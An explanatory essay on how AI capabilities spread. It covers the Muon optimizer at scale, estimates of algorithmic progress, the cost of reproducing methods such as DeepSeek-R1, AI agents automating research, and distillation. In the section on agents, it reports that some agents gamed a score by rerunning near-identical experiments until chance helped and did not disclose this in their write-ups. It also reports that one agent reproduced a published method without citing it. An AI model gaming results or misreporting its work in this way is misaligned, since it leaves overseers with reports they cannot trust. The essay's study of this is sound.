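Muon changes the entries of a matrix whose longer side is 16,384 by a quarter as much as those of a matrix whose longer side is 1,024. In a big model, some parts then learn too slowly while others become unstable. Liu and colleagues cancel this effect by multiplying each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), where A and B are the matrix's dimensions. This makes the changes about as large as AdamW's, so developers can keep the learning rates they had already tuned for AdamW.

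Muon is also awkward to run on thousands of chips. AdamW treats every weight separately, so each chip can update its own share of a matrix, but Muon needs the gradient for the whole matrix at once. Moonshot's version collects the pieces, computes the full update on each chip and keeps only the part that chip needs. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the training compute. Moonshot published the code, along with Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on 5.7 trillion tokens.

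Another fault appeared at 53 billion parameters. Each attention head scores how much one token should draw on another by multiplying a "query" from the first by a "key" from the second. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that under Muon these scores soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable and occasionally makes it fail. Its fix, QK-Clip, checks the highest score S in each head after every step. If S is above 100, it shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys, in the simplest case multiplying each set by √(100/S). If the top score is 400, QK-Clip halves both sets, which brings the score back to 100. In Kimi K2, the scores kept reaching this limit for roughly the first 30% of training and then settled by themselves. The model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters in total, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss.

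Later in July 2025 another Chinese group, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, released GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters. *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025) reports that the team used Muon for nearly all the weights, with five rounds of the evening-out step, as in the speedrun, and Moonshot's factor of 0.2. The team found that Muon sped up learning and tolerated larger batches of text. They limited the attention scores with QK-Norm, an older technique that the speedrun also uses but that didn't suit Kimi K2's type of attention.

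Muon turned out to add little overhead on large models. *Dion* (2025), a paper on a rival optimizer, cites a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for a 405-billion-parameter model, but notes that existing code repeated much of the work across chips. NVIDIA has since added Muon to Megatron, its software for training large models. In a test with Kimi K2 on 256 chips, each chip did 1,029 trillion operations a second on the model itself with Muon, against 1,051 trillion with AdamW. That 2% slowdown is worth accepting if Muon nearly halves the compute needed for training. By September 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) described Muon as increasingly common in pre-training.

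The 52% figure comes from Moonshot's own experiments on smaller models, which the Kimi K2 report cites instead of a second trillion-parameter run with AdamW. The figure is also for training from scratch. When Moonshot fine-tuned an existing public model, Muon did only about as well as AdamW, according to the summary in *MuonAll* (2025), so someone adapting an open-weight model gains little from Muon.

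Muon went from a speedrun record to use in Kimi K2 in nine months. The speedrun supplied a promising optimizer, and a well-funded company found its faults, fixed them and published the fixes. Without that company's work, a small developer who copied Muon straight from the speedrun into a long training run would probably have lost much of the benefit.

### Why a small test can mislead

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the biggest gains in efficiency depend on scale. They define a method's gain, f(C), so that the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one does with C. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−α) with the old method and C^(−β) with the new. Then

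f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

If α equals β, the gain is the same at every scale. If α is three quarters of β, the gain grows tenfold each time compute grows 10,000-fold.

To see which kind of gain is typical, they removed common refinements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, but the combined improvement was 7.9-fold. A laboratory that adds a race trick to an already well-tuned recipe should likewise expect a smaller gain than the race result suggests.

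They then trained models at a range of sizes. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers, the design that replaced them, to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But four refinements made to Transformers since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size. By extrapolation, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

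If most refinements give the same gain at every model size, races on small models are a good way to find them. But a race at one small size is poorly suited to finding an advance like the Transformer, whose advantage might be barely visible at that size. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. Speedrun contributors would discard such methods because they test only on small models.

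The extrapolation is long. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the speedrun model, and the 2023 budget is about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. Better settings for the LSTMs could also narrow the gap. But the two big changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction.

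Some race tricks work at only one scale. A speedrun record takes about 1,440 steps, while the Llama 3 training run that *Dion* examines took about a million. A trick that saves 100 steps at the start of training cuts the speedrun's time by 7% and Llama's by 0.01%. Other tricks are fitted too closely to the race's target, as some of the AI agents' changes were. Jordan has warned that some of the speedrun's changes probably won't scale.

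Even so, the recipe as a whole isn't overfitted to 124 million parameters. On the speedrun's second track, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters, most of the improvement came from adopting the main track's methods more or less all at once. In his 2026 analysis of the speedrun, Gundlach compared training curves at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and found similar gains, slightly larger at the small size. He found no speedrun idea whose benefit clearly grows with scale. But 1.5 billion parameters is only 12 times the speedrun's size, and Kimi K2 has 21 times as many active parameters as that. Muon's problems at scale appeared in longer runs and larger models.

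### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The last column below shows the results of the earlier cost formula if chip performance per dollar doubles every two years.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year | Years to a hundredfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, from the speedrun | Loss of GPT-2-sized models, 2019–2026 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
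| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at the growing budgets of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 6 (range 1–50) | 2.2 |

The 2024 estimate, usually rounded to 3, became the standard figure in policy work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, combines it with a 1.3-fold yearly gain in hardware. The estimate comes from statistics on hundreds of published models. Newer models in that data also tended to have more compute, so it's hard to separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a correction that might reduce the total gain by a factor of ten. They also think some of the apparent improvement over time came from bigger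 budgets, which let developers use ideas they already had.

The highest estimate rests on capabilities instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. They then assume that a model's capability is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. Three families of Llama models, each with a single recipe at several sizes, give an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply a factor of 4 or 5 a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the team doesn't know why it differs.

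Much of the difference between 1.6 and 6 comes from what each study counts. The speedrun fixes the training text, the approximate size of the model and the measure of success. Benchmark scores also improve with better data, post-training, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost more to run. The rest of the gap may well come from scale, because frontier models are large enough to benefit from methods that do little for small models. Ho and colleagues assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this.

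Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large models that all share one modern design. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over a plain Transformer stays constant at twofold.

The speedrun's 1.6 is probably too low for the spread of near-frontier capabilities. A follower who wants a capability that once took C operations needs C/f(C), and if that capability first appeared in a very large model, both C and f(C) are large. Progress is slow for a person with $1,000, though, because many of the big gains don't work at that scale. The argument would fail in the extreme case that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. Further progress in algorithms would then never make an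 old capability cheaper. The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2 rules out that extreme, but a weaker version of the effect would make followers wait longer than the table suggests.

### Progress inside the companies

All these estimates rely on public information, and the leaders' rate could be quite different. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code, even though this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures aren't comparable with the speedrun's 3.28 because code and web text aren't equally predictable.

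Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at METR, fitted two straight lines to this record. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and under eight months at the second.

The acceleration may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years and then solved the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary improvements accumulated and then arrived together, and OpenAI quickly followed them with larger runs that it could have afforded earlier. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". If it is right, the average rate over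 the whole period is a better guide than the recent rate.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which shows that Anthropic's pre-training loss has also fallen over time. He notes that laboratories rarely share this kind of data, and that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Neither company's curve therefore covers all of its private progress.

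Neither company disclosed the methods behind its curve. Outsiders can see that the leaders are progressing quickly, but can't tell how much of this progress comes from secret methods that participants in a public race might rediscover.

### How much time the speedrun can have saved

According to METR's classification, ideas invented in the speedrun made training 1.6 times faster over 22 months, or 1.6^(12/22) ≈ 1.29 times a year. Suppose that all these ideas work equally well on large models, that nobody else would have found them, and that the speedrun keeps producing improvements at the same rate. Suppose also that the cost of a given performance falls 4.24-fold a year, with a factor of 3 from algorithms and 1.41 from chips. Without the speedrun's ideas, the cost would fall 4.24 / 1.29 ≈ 3.28-fold a year. A hundredfold fall would then take 3.9 years instead of 3.2, a delay of about eight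 months.

The result depends on how fast everything else is moving:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, speedrun included | Years to a hundredfold fall | Years without its inventions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 8 months |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 months |

The speedrun could matter a great deal to people who train very small models, for which 1.6 is a reasonable rate. The lower two rows are more relevant to near-frontier capabilities.

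Assuming that all the inventions transfer in full overstates the gain from most of them but understates the gain from Muon. Muon cut the speedrun's time by a factor of 1.26, which is about half of the total 1.6 on a logarithmic scale. Moonshot's 52% implies a factor of 1.9 on larger models. If we use that figure for Muon and still assume that every other invention transfers in full, the total rises from 1.6 to about 2.4. If the race produced such a set of inventions every 22 months, the delay at a rate of 3 would be more than a year and a half, so eight months isn't a strict ceiling.

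But keeping that up would take another invention like Muon every two years, and the speedrun has produced only one. Treating the inventions as a single gain is more realistic. With a one-off gain of g, costs fall to any given level ln g / ln 4.24 years sooner. That is about four months for g = 1.6 and about seven for g = 2.4.

The weakest claim is that nobody else would have found these ideas. Muon's fast way of evening out the updates came from researchers outside the race, and Liu and colleagues list several other new optimizers from the same period that also seemed to beat AdamW. If someone had found an equivalent six months later, the speedrun would have made training cheaper for those six months and changed nothing afterwards. The claim is also weak for the later records. For example, the table for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which METR counts as an invention, draws on published work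 by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The calculation covers only one race, and it leaves out the speedrun's work of testing and combining other people's methods, which produced most of its 31-fold speedup. But that work mainly helps small developers, not companies that can afford to train a near-frontier model. Overall, the speedrun has probably brought near-frontier capabilities forward by a few months at most.

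A race result shrinks the leaders' advantage in effective compute if they were already using it privately, because only the followers gain. A result that is new to everyone helps the leaders too and leaves their advantage unchanged. Suppose a leader has 100 times a follower's compute and a private optimizer that doubles its value, which makes the effective advantage 200 to 1. If a race then publishes an equally good optimizer, the advantage drops to 100 to 1. If the leader's training budget grew 3.5-fold a year, the recent rate at the frontier, and the follower's did not grow, the leader would regain the lost advantage in under seven months.

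Outsiders usually can't tell which of the two happened, because a company that already had the method has little reason to admit it. The follower's costs fall by the same amount either way. Muon was new to the public in 2024, and the large models publicly known to use it come from developers who publish their weights. If the closed laboratories had nothing as good at the time, they could have adopted it as easily as Moonshot did.

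## What it costs to reproduce a published method

A speedrun record is easy to reproduce because it comes with code that runs. With most methods, followers have less to work from, such as a paper without code, a blog post with a few graphs, or only the news that a competitor's product works. Economists measured the cost of copying under such conditions long before language models existed.

### Copying in other industries

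Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. They compared the innovator's costs with a competitor's costs of bringing out a legal imitation, from applied research through to the factory and the marketing launch. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the imitation figures are the innovators' estimates.

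The cost ratio varied widely between products. For about half of them, it was either below 0.4 or above 0.9, and for one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. In a later survey, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield attributes many of these expensive cases to know-how that patents don't disclose, specifically the innovator's detailed experience with related products. Patents did little to stop copying. They raised its cost by a median of 11%, and competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

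Reproducing a published method also takes expertise. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a firm's "absorptive capacity", its ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge, depends largely on what it already knows about the subject. Research spending therefore gives a firm both its own results and the skill to use other people's. Moonshot's work on Muon fits this argument well, since anyone could download the optimizer but making it work in long runs took an experienced team.

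### What a follower saves

Suppose there are ten plausible ways to reach some capability, only one works, and each costs $1 million to test. A developer who tries them in random order will need 5.5 tests on average and spend $5.5 million. A follower with the published recipe needs one test. A follower who has only heard that a competitor succeeded still has ten candidates, but knows that one of them works, which makes the spending much easier to justify. If the competitor's announcement also rules out seven of the ten, the follower's average cost falls to $2 million.

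Failed tests of language models are often small compared with the final training run, so skipping them saves less. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. On that estimate, a follower who repeats only the final run needs 25% to 83% of the leader's compute. Mansfield's 65% falls inside this range, though his figure covers much more than research.

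A follower also gains by waiting. If the cost of a given performance falls 4.24-fold a year (the middle rate used earlier), a follower who starts a year later needs 6–20% of what the leader spent on compute. This saving overlaps slightly with the first, since the leader's own recipe may be part of the year's algorithmic progress.

Copying a competitor is in some ways easier in AI than in older industries, and in other ways harder. An AI developer can download and build on an open-weight model that someone else spent millions of dollars training, a head start that a drug company can't get from a competitor's half-built factory. It can also buy worked answers from the model it wants to imitate. But customers of a closed AI model see only its outputs, while a machinery maker can buy a competitor's product and take it apart. Some training runs are also so expensive that most followers couldn't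 afford them even with perfect instructions.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

One company demonstrated a reasoning model, another published a way to build one, and small groups then reproduced parts of the capability for very little money. This sequence shows how much the demonstration and the published method were each worth.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) announced o1. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, against 9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning and showed that accuracy kept rising with more compute, both in training and when answering, but it published no recipe, data or cost. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Competitors still learned which general approach worked and that it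 was worth spending a lot of compute on.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with open weights and a detailed description of the training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built first. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, its pre-trained model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. It trained the model on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions with a single numerical result, and gave it no human-written solutions to imitate. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for laying out its reasoning in the required format.

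The learning rule, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the i-th answer earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The older method, PPO, usually needs a second network of similar size to predict the rewards, so GRPO also saves memory and compute.

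This rule only works if the starting model is already fairly good. When all 16 answers are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 is

1 − (1 − p)^16

R1-Zero started from a strong model, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. If a model has a 15.6% chance of answering a question correctly, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, this drops to 15%, and at 0.1% to under 2%. A developer who applied the same recipe to a weak model would therefore use most of the compute on answers the model can't learn from.

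R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It then had the resulting model write many solutions and kept the correct ones. It added examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, for a total of about 800,000 examples, and used them for another round of fine-tuning. The last stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and covered reasoning and general helpfulness.

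The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. On the 2025 exam, whose questions came out after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%. R1 was further behind outside mathematics, scoring 30% against 47% on a test of factual knowledge and 53% against 62% on one of two tests of practical programming. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems had closed the gap in mathematical reasoning, but it teaches a model few facts that it didn't learn in pre-training.

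An updated version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper puts the training cost at $294,000, based on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Training R1-Zero took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours, and training R1 took 41,000.

DeepSeek must have drawn on more than OpenAI's announcement. Its researchers had published GRPO in 2024, months before o1 appeared, and the company finished V3 that December. It could turn a rough hint into a working method within months because it had already been doing related research, as Cohen and Levinthal would have predicted.

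### Reproductions for under $500

Several small groups published their own reasoning models in the first months of 2025, and their very low budgets attracted a lot of attention. The table compares these models with R1.

| Project | Cost of the training run | Starting model | Training material | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Checkable problems and mostly its own models' answers | 79.8% |
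| TinyZero | Under $30 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Computer-generated number puzzles | – |
| Sky-T1 | Under $450 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 answers from QwQ-32B-Preview | 43% |
| s1 | About $20 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 answers from Gemini | 50–57% |
| Open-R1, 7-billion model | – | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 answers from R1 | 53% |

The 2024 AIME had 30 questions across its two papers, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences mean little.

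TinyZero, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, is the only one of the four small projects that repeated R1-Zero's central experiment. The team used reinforcement learning to train small models from Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to propose a solution, check it and try again, while one with half a billion parameters never got beyond guessing. The experiment confirmed that the method works outside DeepSeek and that it needs a base model above some minimum quality, but it produced a model specialized in Countdown. The training data was also free, because a program can generate and check an unlimited number of puzzles.

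Another Berkeley group released Sky-T1 shortly before R1. The team had QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, write out its reasoning on 17,000 problems. They then fine-tuned an ordinary Qwen model on the results for 19 hours on eight H100s, without any reinforcement learning. On the AIME, Sky-T1 roughly matched the 45% that OpenAI reported for o1-preview, an early release of o1. On graduate-level science questions it scored 57%, well below o1-preview's 73%.

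The s1 team, led from Stanford, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which costs roughly $20 at $3 per chip-hour. The model scored 50% on the AIME, and 57% when the researchers added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to stop it from finishing early. The $20 covers one training run and excludes the earlier work of collecting 59,000 questions with Gemini's answers and filtering them to find the best 1,000.

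Open-R1, a project of the AI company Hugging Face, had the larger aim of publicly rebuilding the training data and code for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had released the model's weights and described its training, but kept the data and code private. Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on answers from R1, roughly matched the model of the same size that DeepSeek had made the same way. Open-R1 thus reproduced the cheapest part of DeepSeek's work, but did not train anything on the scale of R1 itself. Its datasets and code made this kind of fine-tuning easier for the next group.

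None of these groups built a reasoning model from scratch. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen2.5, takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. The s1 run used about 10^19. Alibaba therefore used over 300,000 times as much compute to train the starting model as Stanford used to fine-tune it. Sky-T1, s1 and Open-R1 also relied on another model that could already reason.

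These projects showed that it is cheap to add a skill to a model that almost has it. That matters a great deal for the spread of capabilities, since strong open-weight models are free. But a follower has to pay for much more of the process if it wants to go beyond what the best open base model can support, or if it can't find a suitable model to learn from.

### The price of the whole recipe

Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, gives an idea of that larger bill. The institute published the pre-training text, the code, the intermediate versions of the model and every later stage of training. Almost nobody else releases this much for a 32-billion-parameter model. Training the reasoning model of that size took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or roughly $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is more than nine times R1's headline cost and over 100,000 times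 that of s1, for a model with a twentieth of R1's parameters.

Olmo 3 came close to the best open-weight models of its size but was well behind the frontier. Repeating its training run would produce a model that is already free to download, so there is little reason to follow the recipe exactly. The recipe is useful to people who want to change something, for example by replacing the training text or testing a new optimizer under realistic conditions. They can start from a setup that works and compare their results with the published ones at each stage. A team that does this a few times also builds the skills it will need to use the next paper published without code.

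### What headline costs omit

The largest cost missing from R1's $294,000 is that of training its base model, V3. DeepSeek had earlier estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, also at $2 per chip-hour, and warned that this excluded previous research and experiments. The R1 figure also excludes trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, which Guo and colleagues used to test the method before scaling it up.

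The count of chip-hours leaves out the labour of preparing data. DeepSeek's staff had to collect tens of thousands of mathematics, programming and science problems with answers that a program could verify, and create and validate tests for thousands of programming problems. Human annotators rewrote examples of reasoning in a more natural style and checked the versions that a model produced from them. The company also assembled 66,000 pairs of ranked answers to teach helpfulness and 106,000 labelled answers to teach safety.

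The final runs for V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. If DeepSeek's spending on experiments was in the range that Cottier and colleagues estimated, total compute would cost $7 million to $24 million. Adding research staff, which they put at 29–49% of development costs, would bring the total to about $10 million to $46 million, or 34 to 157 times the headline figure. This is only an indication of scale, because the ratios come from other companies' models and DeepSeek's salaries and working methods may be quite different.

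Building a model like R1 in 2024 without anyone else's model would have cost closer to the tens of millions of dollars. A developer who wanted to add reasoning to V3-Base in February 2025 would have spent about $294,000 on compute, because the base model was free and DeepSeek had already found out which approach worked. That developer would still have needed access to hundreds of chips and people who knew how to use them.

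### Whether AI agents make copying cheaper

If a good part of the cost is skilled labour, AI agents that can turn a paper into working code would lower it. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun. They made 19 tasks out of its first 21 records. In each task, an agent received the code of one record and had to match the speed of the next. It worked either without help or with hints in up to three forms: pseudocode (an outline of the program in plain steps), a description in words, and a short imitation of a research paper. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

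share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it recovered 50%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best results with pseudocode (about 43%) and with all three hints together (46%). DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it introduced bugs when it tried to carry out complicated instructions. Agents had particular trouble with the record that switched to FlexAttention, and giving them its documentation didn't help. Errors also accumulated when o3-mini had to build each record on its own previous code instead of the human version. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

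Those models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. METR's and Recursive's trials showed that by the summer of 2026, agents were improving on much later speedrun records that nobody had beaten yet. Some of the later progress may come from memory of the public records.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a method the models couldn't have seen. At Epoch AI, they asked agents to invent a new post-training technique and compared the results with a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seems to have done so by reusing older techniques. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both agents repeated almost identical runs until chance produced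 a better score, and they mentioned this in their write-ups only in passing or not at all.

In a follow-up to this experiment, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after some disappointing experiments, and neither model matched the paper. The researchers concluded that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck. The follow-up covered only one method in one setting, so it doesn't show how often agents fail to reproduce methods in general.

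Agents do much better when the problem and the measure of success are fixed. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments and interpreted the results on eight AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Agents have done worse on open-ended work. In the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' own authors rejected the results.

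Reproducing a published method looks more like the first kind of task, since the follower knows what result to expect and can tell when they have reached it. Agents should therefore help copiers sooner than they help inventors. However, if staff account for 29–49% of a project's cost, agents that did all of the staff's work for free would directly cut the total by at most about half. At the middle rate used above, cheaper compute cuts the total by as much in three to six months. Choosing experiments better would also save some compute, but the final training run would cost as much as before.

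The bigger change may be in who can attempt a reproduction. An organisation with money for chips but no experienced researchers has so far had little absorptive capacity, and capable agents could supply some of it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the relevant skills are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. For now, the misleading write-ups that Owen and Bye found are a serious obstacle for such an organisation, because it lacks the experts needed to notice that a reported success was only noise.

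## Copying a model through its outputs

Stanford's s1 learned to reason from 1,000 answers that Gemini wrote. According to American developers, several Chinese companies have collected millions of answers from Claude and ChatGPT for much the same purpose. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and most of it is uncontroversial. Developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, counts this as authorised, along with distilling from an open model under a permissive licence. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's closed model against its terms of service.

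### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training minimises

−Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "rain" 60%, "snow" 30% and "fog" 10%. From this one example, the student learns that snow is plausible and three times as likely as fog.

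A customer of a closed model normally sees only the word the model picked. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out the original method. The follower instead sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to predict them token by token, as in pre-training. This takes more examples but requires only text, not the teacher's weights, and the student can have a completely different design. The follower also doesn't need the recipe, because the answers already reflect the developer's data, paid experts and failed experiments.

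A teacher model can also write practice problems or grade the student model's work. Lambert thinks most distillation is more mundane than the word suggests, and consists of using a strong model to clean up and refine existing text.

### What passes over and what doesn't

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares these models' scores with R1's on the AIME, MATH (a set of easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

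| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but fell to 34% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. Distillation easily transfers a way of working through problems, but a few billion tokens can't supply all the facts a large model learns from trillions. OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to do worse on questions that test recall.

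Distillation only partly transfers skills that need long practice. A student model that imitates good answers doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes, so developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which requires the student to make its own attempts. Generating these attempts is most of the cost, according to Lambert, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

Distillation makes reinforcement learning easier to start. If copied examples raise a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, its chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right rises from under 2% to 56%.

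The results of copying are also hard to predict. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a strong teacher's answers. Safeguards probably don't transfer, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns, because someone copying a model for its coding skill has no reason to collect its refusals.

### How much compute it saves

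In a nearly controlled test by DeepSeek, distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model worked much better than training the same base model with reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model scored 73% on the AIME and 62% on GPQA. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 47% and 55% after more than 10,000 steps.

It's harder to say how much distillation saves a company training a large general model. Epoch AI estimates the saving at several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Distilling from R1 seemed to reduce the pre-training compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only by a factor of several on GPQA. Olmo 3 outperformed other open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving there. The evidence is patchy, according to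 the essay, and some of it measures savings in training text while some measures savings in model size.

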